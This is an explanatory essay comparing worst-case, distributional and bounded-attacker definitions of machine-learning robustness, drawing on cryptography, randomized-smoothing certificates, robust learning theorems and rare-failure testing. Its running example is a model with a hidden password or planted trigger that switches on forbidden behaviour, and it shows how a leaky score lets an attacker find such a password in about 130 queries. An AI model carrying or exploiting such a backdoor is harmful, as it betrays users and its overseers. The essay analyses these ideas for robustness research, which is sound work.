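# Defining robustness by how hard failures are to find rather than by worst case

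## Three ways to define robustness, shown on one example

In machine learning, a system is robust if it keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. The subject developed around image classifiers. From about 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture, often too small to see, could make a neural network mislabel it, and a long contest between new attacks and new defences followed. Most of the mathematical work on defence has tried to prove that no picture within some distance of the original will be mislabelled.

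Cryptographers have long accepted a standard weaker than security against every possible attacker. Anyone with unlimited computing power can break every scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key, but people use such schemes because no real attacker has that much power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether machine learning could also rely on attackers' limited computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly proposed measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly.

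A system takes an input, such as a picture, a prompt or a string of bits, and returns an output. A *failing input* is one that makes the system do something it must not do, and the *failure set* is the set of all failing inputs. An attacker tries to find a failing input. Some attackers can only send inputs and read the outputs, while others have access to the full code and weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Attackers also differ in their budget of computing time, queries, working hours or money.

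There are then three things one can ask about the failure set, and each gives a definition of robustness.

- Does a failing input exist? A system has *worst-case robustness* if there is none among the inputs the attacker is free to use. Often these are the inputs within a *perturbation budget*, a limit on how far the attacker may move an input from the original.
- How probable is a failing input? A system has *distributional robustness* if the probability of failure stays below a stated level when inputs come from a stated distribution.
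- What does it cost to find one? A system has *bounded-attacker robustness* if no attacker within a stated budget finds a failing input with more than a stated probability. Where the budget is computing time, the term is *computational robustness*.

Cryptography has long distinguished worst-case security from security against a bounded attacker. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) called a system unconditionally secure if it resists every attack, even with unlimited computation, and computationally secure if unlimited computation would break it but the amount required makes an attack impractical. The only unconditionally secure system in common use was the one-time pad, which needs a random key as long as the message. Diffie and Hellman found it too unwieldy for most purposes and wrote about computationally secure systems.

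### A model that fails on one password

Suppose a model takes a 128-bit string as input, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The model behaves well on all of them except one, its password, which makes it do something forbidden.

Under the worst-case definition, the model is not robust, and the result would be the same if half of all inputs failed. The result changes only if the attacker cannot reach the password. For example, an attacker who can flip at most ten bits of a given input can reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ strings. If the password is not one of them, the model is worst-case robust around that input.

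On uniformly random inputs, the probability of failure is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work with researchers at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton looks at failures too rare for random sampling to find, given a model, a distribution of inputs and a specification of the catastrophe. His example is a tester who can run the model a billion times, when the failure is rarer than one in a billion. A billion random runs of the password model would hit the failing input with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so the test would almost certainly find no failure, just as it would for a model with no password. The failure probability depends on the input distribution, though. If one request in a thousand comes from somebody who knows the password and types it, the same model fails with probability one in a thousand.

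We can also measure how hard the password is to find. An attacker who guesses blindly, never repeating a guess, needs about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, which would take about 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion tries per second. The bounded-attacker definition uses the probability that an attacker limited to *q* guesses succeeds, which here is *q*/2¹²⁸. For 2⁶⁰ guesses (about 10¹⁸), this is 2⁻⁶⁸, or roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹.

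This arithmetic assumes that the password is uniformly random and that a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. The second assumption fails if the model also returns a score that rises with every correct bit. The attacker can then flip the bits one at a time, keep each flip that raises the score, and find the password within about 130 queries, even though the failure set and its probability have not changed.

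### The same function at very different attack costs

So far the attacker has had *black-box access*, which means seeing only the system's outputs. An attacker with *white-box access* also has the full code and weights. How hard the failure is for that attacker to find depends on how the model checks the password.

The careless way is to write the password into the program. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) gives a short example that compares the user's input with a long string in the source code and prints secret information if the two match. Most programs are fairly easy to read, even after compilation, so an attacker who gets the code can look the string up. If a model holds its 128 bits in plain form among its weights, an attacker can likewise read them from a file instead of making 2¹²⁷ guesses.

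The careful way uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Diffie and Hellman described it for computer logins. When a user picks a password *PW*, the computer calculates *f*(*PW*) and stores the result instead of the password. At each later login, it applies *f* to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. They thought it reasonable for computing *f* once to take a million instructions, which cost about ten cents at the time, and wanted inverting it to take 10³⁰ or more. The function *f* is public. A thief who steals the stored value cannot log in by typing it, because the computer would apply *f* to it and get a different value.

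Suppose the model does the same with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a string of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length. An attacker who reads the weights then gets only the hash of the password. This white-box attacker has a small advantage, because they can test guesses on private hardware with no rate limit or log. But the expected number of guesses is still about 2¹²⁷, provided the hash has no weakness that allows a shortcut.

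The comparison is fair only if the hash is long enough. If its output were only as long as the password, other inputs could easily share the stored value. Diffie and Hellman calculated that a random-looking function with equally many inputs and outputs leaves two matching inputs on average, including the original. With a 256-bit hash, a second match among the 128-bit strings is unlikely enough to ignore. The careless and careful models then give identical answers on every input, so they have the same failure set and the same failure probability. But somebody who holds the weights needs around 10³⁸ times as much work to find the failure in the careful model.

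The three definitions differ mainly in what they depend on. Once the attacker's allowed inputs and their distribution are fixed, worst-case and distributional robustness depend only on the system's input-output function. How hard failures are to find also depends on the code that computes the function and on how much of that code the attacker can see.

How hard a failure is to find also depends on prior knowledge. Whoever chose the password needs only one try, with or without the weights, and so does a dishonest trainer who plants a *trigger* in a model (an input pattern that switches on a hidden failure). Partial knowledge also helps. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, studied programs that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, the simplest form of the password model. He aimed for protection that leaves someone reading the code with little better than a dictionary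 attack, which means trying each password on a list of likely ones. No useful list exists for 128 random bits, but if a person picked the password from the million most common ones, an ordinary computer can hash the whole list in about a second, even though the failure probability on uniformly random inputs is still 2⁻¹²⁸.

Hashing does not work for every secret. Wee recounts that Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no general method can rewrite programs so that their code reveals nothing beyond their input-output behaviour. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai describe functions with a secret key that no efficient algorithm can extract from inputs and outputs, but that an attacker can always extract from any program that computes the function. Even for the password model, Wee's construction needs an unusually strong assumption, roughly that inverting a certain function is hardly ever easier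 than exhaustive search, and he showed that a similar assumption is necessary.

### Hash collisions

Cryptographers use hash functions even though these functions are certain to have *collisions*, which are pairs of different strings with the same hash. A hash function with *n*-bit outputs has 2ⁿ possible outputs, but there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most *n* bits, so at least two of those strings must share a hash. Every such function therefore fails by the worst-case standard, and no design can avoid this.

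To save space, Diffie and Hellman proposed authenticating a million-bit message using a 50-bit digest of it. On average, 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰ messages share each digest, and any of them would pass as the original. The scheme relied on nobody being able to find such a message. Fifty bits would be far too few today, since modern hardware can work through 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, candidates. SHA-1, a hash standard from 1995, also had collisions from the start, and they became a practical danger when researchers published the first one in 2017, after a computation of about 2⁶³ steps.

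"Nobody can find one" is hard to define exactly. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, pointed out that for every hash function there is a short, fast program that prints a collision already written into it. That program exists whether or not anybody can write it down. So the claim that no efficient collision-finder exists is false for every hash function, and people mean that none is "known to man". The password model has the same problem, because a program that prints the password is only a line or two long.

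The traditional remedy is to draw the secret at random after fixing the attacker's program. A guess built into the program is then right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bounded-attacker definition makes sense again. This works well for passwords, but Rogaway thought it a poor fit for SHA-1, because its designers published one function and never indicated that they had drawn it at random from a family. He preferred theorems that give an explicit recipe for turning any break of a protocol built on the hash into a collision. A released AI model looks more like SHA-1 than like a randomly drawn password, since it is one fixed object that attackers can study for as long as it stays in use.

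### Infeasibility, signatures and falling attack costs

Proofs about attackers need a more exact term than "infeasible". An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every *n*-bit password takes 2ⁿ steps, so it does not run in polynomial time. A probability is *negligible* if, as *n* grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *n*, as 2⁻ⁿ does. Garg and colleagues define a one-way function as one that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert on random inputs with more than negligible probability. The existence of such functions is a standard assumption, and most of cryptography depends on it.

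These definitions describe what happens as *n* grows, so they don't apply to a single system with *n* fixed at 128. For a single system, cryptographers count the operations an attack needs. "128-bit security" means that the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations.

A *digital signature* is a tag on a message that only the holder of a secret key can make, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. Seeing valid tags on other messages doesn't enable an outsider to make one for a new message. Suppose the model checks for a signature instead of a password, and misbehaves on every message that carries a valid one. It then has at least one failing input for every message that could be signed, but its weights contain only the public key. Someone who has read every weight can therefore recognise a failing input but has no feasible way to make one.

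That protection lasts only as long as nobody finds a better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on HAWK, a signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. According to the cryptographer Aumasson in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the attack cut the estimated security of HAWK-512 from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits, and speculatively to as little as 81. A 20-bit drop means an attack takes about a million times less work. At 108 bits, the attack is still far from practical. The estimate fell even though the scheme and the valid signatures an attacker might forge had not changed.

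Anyone who relies on bounded-attacker robustness therefore has to allow for undiscovered attacks, and AI systems are now helping to discover them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

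## Worst-case robustness: what it guarantees and what it costs to obtain

The password model fails the worst-case test because of a single input. Real image classifiers get some ordinary photographs wrong, so hardly any would pass either. Researchers therefore measure how often worst-case robustness fails. The *adversarial risk*, or robust risk, is the probability that, for a natural input *x* drawn from a distribution *D*, at least one change within a perturbation budget makes the system err. This measure is partly distributional because *x* is drawn at random, but it still ignores how hard a failing input is to find.

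### Which label counts as correct

Write *h*(*x*) for the system's answer and *c*(*x*) for the true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared two common definitions of adversarial risk with a perturbation budget ρ:

- *Original label*: the probability that some *z* within distance ρ of *x* has *h*(*z*) ≠ *c*(*x*).
- *True label of the changed input*: the probability that some *z* within distance ρ of *x* has *h*(*z*) ≠ *c*(*z*).

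The original-label and true-label definitions agree for tiny changes to a photograph, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. They can differ when an allowed change alters the correct answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so a program that solves the task perfectly has an adversarial risk of 1 under the original-label definition and 0 under the true-label definition.

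Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the true-label definition, which counts only real mistakes. But it is harder to use, because a tester needs the correct label for every changed input, including inputs that nobody has labelled. The original-label definition requires only the label of *x*.

The choice also affects what a system can learn. Suppose the correct answer is either the first bit of a string or the second, and the two bits are equal in all natural data. The two rules then agree on every natural input, so no amount of data will reveal which is right. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so whatever the learner outputs has a true-label risk of at least one half under one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues generalised this argument to show that if a learner must work for every data distribution, a reasonable number of examples is enough to learn robustly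 in the true-label sense only for trivial classes, which contain either one candidate rule or two that disagree on every input. This holds even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

### Certificates and randomized smoothing

A *certificate* is a proof, for one input, that the system gives the same answer everywhere within a stated distance of it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method always determines whether any perturbation within that distance changes the answer. A conservative method either proves that none does or gives no result, and it sometimes gives no result even when a proof is possible. In 2019, exact methods had been scaled only to moderate-sized networks, with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes).

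Randomized smoothing is a conservative method that avoids analysing the network at all. It starts from any classifier *f*. To classify an image *x*, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs *f* on each copy and returns the most common answer. This gives a new, smoothed classifier *g*. Suppose *f* gives the top answer on noisy copies of *x* with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* then gives the same answer at every point closer to *x* than

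*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value with a fraction *p* of the standard normal distribution below it. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), with pixel values from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 1.16. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 can change one pixel from black to white, 100 pixels by 25 steps out of 255 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

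The proof assumes the worst *f* that fits the 99% figure. For this *f*, the 1% of noise that produces another answer all lies on one side of *x*, beyond a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.16, away. If the attacker moves *x* by 0.5 towards that boundary, the top answer's share falls from 99% to about 91%. The majority answer cannot change until *x* reaches the boundary, where the share falls to 50%. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a radius larger than 1.16 from the 99% figure alone.

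Smoothing therefore turns a distributional fact about *f*, that other answers are rare under Gaussian noise, into a worst-case guarantee about *g*. *f* may still fail in small regions near *x*, but these failures don't change the output of *g*, which is the answer *f* gives most often under the noise.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. About 690 copies that all agree are enough to establish *p* ≥ 0.99 at that confidence. The radius grows slowly as more copies are added, and certifying 4σ (2.0 in the example) takes roughly 100,000 unanimous copies. An ordinary prediction takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But the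 smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close, so an attacker can make it abstain by pushing an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, the best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of test images, and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Later methods do better, at least on easy data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at radius 1.25. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales to models with a billion parameters using a different, deterministic kind of certificate, based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change as the input moves. *LipNeXt* describes smoothing as unsuitable for security-critical uses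 because smoothing certifies a small share of inputs wrongly, typically below 0.1%, and needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model per image.

### Do certificates amount to security?

In their position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) mainly argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, which need not be the distance to the nearest attack. An image that somebody has already tampered with can also have a certificate, which then certifies the wrong answer as stable. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. Smoothing certifies every image for that class, with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5.

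Cullen and colleagues accept a partial answer. Suppose the defender knows that an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than ε. Then the classifier would have given the original image the same label, and only its ordinary errors remain. This works only if something limits the attacker to ε. The rules of a laboratory test do that, but a deployed system that accepts any upload does not.

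The choice of distance also limits the guarantee. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by a single step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.52, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16. Rotating or shifting the image can move it much further without looking suspicious. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

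Cullen and colleagues say that more useful certificates would have to cover several kinds of change at once, including some that no pixel distance describes, such as edits to a sequence of text. Researchers would also need to extend certificates beyond classifiers, test them on data that resembles real use, and publish comparable figures for time and memory. Users would need openly audited code, and would need to know how a certified radius compares with the spacing of their own data and how to combine certification with other security checks. Cullen and colleagues grant the counterargument that a partial guarantee still improves security, but think the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. The theorem behind smoothing is still correct for the changes it covers, but it remains to be shown that real attackers are confined to those changes.

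### Why failing inputs often lie close by

A system can have a large certified radius only at inputs that are far from any failing input. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes this hard for any system that makes errors at all.

The reason is *concentration of measure*. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√*n*, so for large *n* nearly all of the sphere lies in a thin band around any equator. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions a cap holding 1% of the sphere extends to a height of only 0.10 above the equator, and almost every other point is close to the equator and therefore close to the cap. On a circle, the same 1% would leave the average point about a quarter of a turn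 away. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves more generally that almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie a short step from any set that is not too small, regardless of the shape of the boundary between classes.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on an artificial task in which a classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true label never changed, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The distances clustered tightly around this average, so an attacker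 able to move each point by up to about 0.18 could make the network fail from roughly half of all starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The error rate of that network is unknown because it was too low to measure by sampling, but Gilmer and colleagues could estimate the rate for a simpler network. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where α₁*z*₁² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² = 1, where the *z*'s are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the 500 α's were outside this range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point mixes all 500 directions, so the effects of the wrong α's average out. An attacker who has the weights can find an error with a few lines of linear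 algebra, by computing the α's and choosing a direction whose α is above 1. The network misclassifies the point on the inner sphere that lies in that direction. Random testing would need around 10²⁰ samples to find an error.

They also proved that on the inner sphere the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*, where μ is the error rate. In 500 dimensions this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.41 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, so reducing the error rate by eighteen orders of magnitude raises the bound only about fourfold.

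The theorem applies only when the error rate is above zero. With an unlimited supply of training points, the ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution with no failing inputs. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and kept training it on a limited data set, its average loss improved while its worst-case loss got much worse, and failing inputs reappeared after 1,000 steps.

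Real images are also less evenly spread than points on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data, but an actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore does not explain why image classifiers are this fragile, and their robustness can improve before their ordinary error rate limits it. The existence of a nearby failing input also does not determine how many queries an attacker needs to find it.

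### Tasks where robust learning is infeasible

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

They gave evidence against the second reason. If a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, a learner can try every candidate on the data and keep the one with the lowest adversarial risk. The number of examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the running time can be exponential.

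For the third reason, they constructed a classification task that a simple linear rule solves when there is no attacker. A robust classifier exists, and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but no efficient *statistical-query* learner can find it. This broad class of learners uses the data only through approximate averages, as most standard training methods do, including stochastic gradient descent. The construction hides two well-separated groups of points in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space, arranged so that their averages look almost the same as those of plain Gaussian noise. Even with exponentially precise averages, such a learner needs exponentially many of them.

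A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers all efficient learners but relies on a cryptographic assumption. It uses a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from truly random bits without a secret key, here the factorisation of a large number. With the key, telling them apart is easy. The learner has to separate generated strings from random ones, and each string has an extra bit in front that gives away its class. Reading that bit is enough when there is no attacker. An attacker can overwrite it, which forces the classifier to rely on the remaining bits. A classifier with the key built in can do this, but a learner that sees only examples cannot discover the key.

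Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this example. The key allows a classifier to recognise an intact generated string but does not help it repair a damaged one. To tolerate *c* flipped bits in a string of length *n*, the classifier has to try about *nᶜ* candidate repairs, which is 10³⁰ for *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 10. Whether a faster method exists is an open problem in number theory. Degwekar and colleagues fixed the example with an error-correcting code, which makes damaged strings repairable. Their version assumes only that one-way functions exist and has an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run.

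These tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues asked whether anything similar could occur with natural data. Their "win-win" theorem shows that if some task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then the task can be used to build one-way functions, and from them secret-key cryptography. If the task has certain other natural properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key cryptography. So either robust learning is feasible or cryptographers gain a new source of hard problems. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if sorting photographs were such a source. Their optimistic interpretation is that whenever a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient way to learn it also exists but has not yet been discovered.

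The theorem does not fully support that reading. It applies only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. If different learners are defeated by different attackers, the task would yield no cryptography but could still be hard. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, which can be far too slow in practice. The one-way functions that prevent the defender from learning here can also prevent an attacker from finding failures in other settings.

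### Checking and training a robust system

Checking a finished system is hard too. For neural networks, finding the nearest error to a given input is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A verifier who wants a proof has to rule out every failing input within the budget, whereas an attacker needs only one, which gradient search often finds. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that real-valued inputs have infinitely many perturbations to check, so it is unclear how to compute the adversarial risk at all without strong assumptions about the functions involved.

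The usual way to obtain a robust system is *adversarial training*, in which the developer searches for harmful perturbations of each training example and trains the model to handle them. In its ideal form, this finds the classifier in a given class that misclassifies the fewest training examples under their worst allowed perturbations. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that even the ideal form can fail, because for some very simple classes, every learner that must pick a member of the class fails to generalise, however much data it has.

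*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) solves the data problem by running ideal adversarial training on many random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The number of training runs depends on the dual VC dimension, *d*\*. The ordinary VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, and it determines how much data ordinary learning needs. For some classes, *d*\* is as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, or 2,047 when *d* = 10. Montasser proved that for these classes, any learner that relies on ideal adversarial training as a subroutine needs at least *d*\* runs, however much data it has. For many natural classes *d*\* is much smaller, and for linear classifiers it equals *d*.

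### The 2026 learning theorems

Hanneke and Shaeiri (September 2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, about (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to get the adversarial risk below ε with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, about (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest adversarial risk in the class. Montasser independently proved the first bound slightly earlier. The best previous bounds could be exponential in *d*.

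The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- There are two labels, and the class has finite VC dimension.
- Training examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, which can be any distribution.
- The learner knows which perturbations the attacker may make to each input. These can be of any kind.
- The learner may output a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote.
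- An error means a wrong answer against the original label.

The method trains classifiers on random subsets of the data, keeping each example with probability one half, and combines them by vote. When zero risk is possible, each classifier correctly handles all perturbations of the examples in its subset. A classifier can therefore err on *r* particular examples only if its subset left out all *r*, which happens for only a fraction 2⁻ʳ of subsets. The finite VC dimension limits how many different patterns of errors can occur. Together, these facts imply that there cannot be many examples on which the vote would fail if they were held out of training.

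This does not contradict the impossibility result of Gourdeau and colleagues, which uses the true-label definition. The original-label definition makes learning possible partly by lowering the target. In the odd-or-even task with uniformly random strings and one allowed flip, the best classifier in the class of parity rules gives the same answer to everything and is wrong half the time. A learner can easily come within ε of that error rate, but the resulting classifier is useless. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows a related limit under smoothness assumptions. In the worst case, attacks add an error that even someone who knows the data distribution exactly cannot avoid, so more data cannot remove it.

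The September theorem also concerns data, not computing time. The exact method averages over all 2ᵐ subsets of *m* examples. Sampling subsets greatly reduces their number, but each subset still requires a run of ideal adversarial training, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for neural networks.

A theorem in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) does address computing time, but under much narrower assumptions. The paper measures robustness by *boundary volume*, the probability that a random input lies within distance *r* of a point where the classifier's answer changes. This measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, but adversarial risk against the original label is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error rate.

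Their result assumes that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, where *d* is now the number of dimensions, and that the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most *r*. The labels can be arbitrary. The learner outputs a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best classifier with boundary volume at most *Kr* at every radius *r*, for a fixed number *K*. The output's own boundary volume is at most a constant times *Kr*. When *Kr* is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly *d* raised to the power *K*²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches a known lower bound for statistical-query learners with the same accuracy target but no robustness requirement, so robustness adds almost nothing to the computing time in this setting.

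The older algorithm for this problem fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies inputs by whether its value exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier is accurate but can be fragile. An obvious fix is to require that the polynomial vary little within distance *r* of a typical input, but computing its highest and lowest values within that distance is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues avoid this computation by giving the polynomial one more variable, *a*, representing distance. They require, approximately, that the polynomial increase at least as fast in *a* as it can change in any direction of the input. The values at *a* = −*r* and *a* = *r* are then lower and upper bounds on the polynomial within distance *r*, so each input has its own certificate. Lange and colleagues credit the idea of the extra variable to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

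The running time is polynomial in *d* only when *K* and ε are fixed, and the exponent grows with *K*²/ε², which is 100 for *K* = 1 and ε = 0.1, before constants and logarithms. Without the Gaussian assumption or any other assumption on the data, learning this class can take exponentially many examples, since the inputs might be widely separated points with arbitrary labels. Lange and colleagues also describe another group's recent method that makes no assumption about the distribution. It takes a classifier that somebody claims is robust and either rejects the claim or returns a repaired classifier. The guaranteed radius then shrinks by a factor of about √*d*, which is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. For an image with 150,528 colour values, the factor is nearly 400.

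## Distributional robustness: failures are improbable

Distributional robustness allows failing inputs to exist as long as they rarely come up. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define the *failure probability* of a system as

*p* = E[*c*(*X*, *Z*)],

where *X* is an input drawn from a stated distribution *D*, *Z* stands for everything else that happens by chance, and *c* is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Chance matters for language models because they usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt then has a failure probability of its own, and *p* is the average over *D*.

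### Probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard between the average and the worst case. Perturbations are drawn at random from within the attacker's budget, and an input counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of them cause an error. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of the perturbations. With ρ = 0, the standard differs from the worst-case one only in ignoring failures so sparse that a random perturbation has zero probability of hitting them.

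The weaker standard reduces accuracy less. For two Gaussian clouds of points in *d* dimensions, Robey and colleagues compared the error rate of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the best ordinary error rate. The gap shrinks like 1/√*d* for any fixed ρ above zero, but not at ρ = 0. This is again due to concentration of measure. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions 99% of random perturbations move the image less than 4.2% of the permitted distance towards any given flat boundary. A classifier can therefore pass at ρ = 0.01 with a boundary only 5% of the permitted distance away, even though an attacker who knows the direction can easily cross it.

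Robey and colleagues also proved that the standard can reduce the number of training examples needed. For any ρ₀ below one half, they constructed a class of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples, while a constant number is enough for any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. When ρ₀ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20.

This gain does not hold for every class. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that for every ρ there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which no learner that must output a classifier from the class can succeed, however much data it has. A loss that rises gradually with the share of harmful perturbations, instead of jumping at ρ, avoids the problem. If the learner may output a classifier from outside the class, the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri implies that even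 worst-case learning needs only a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

Robey and colleagues' experiments show how far apart the two standards can be. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255:

| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under a gradient attack |
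|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training gave the best results on random perturbations but no protection against an attacker who searches for failures. Raman and colleagues call the opponent in this definition a "lazy adversary", who samples a perturbation instead of looking for a bad one. But adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product, according to *PRBench* (2025), a comparison of 13 training methods.

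### What failure-free tests can prove

A system with failure probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3/*n*. For a million tests, that bound is about 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

If the true failure rate is one in a billion, a billion uses produce one failure on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%. Reducing that probability to 1% requires a failure rate of about 10⁻¹¹. Establishing that rate would take 3 × 10¹¹ tests without a failure, or 300 tests for every later use. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of driving 100 million miles faultlessly. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet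 that standard, the company would have to drive them 300 million miles without an accident.

Small test sets give very loose bounds on the failure rate. In an experiment in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model failed in 8 of 100,000 runs. At that rate, a batch of 512 runs has a 96% chance of containing no failures, but a failure-free batch of that size only shows that the rate is below 0.6%, about 70 times the measured rate.

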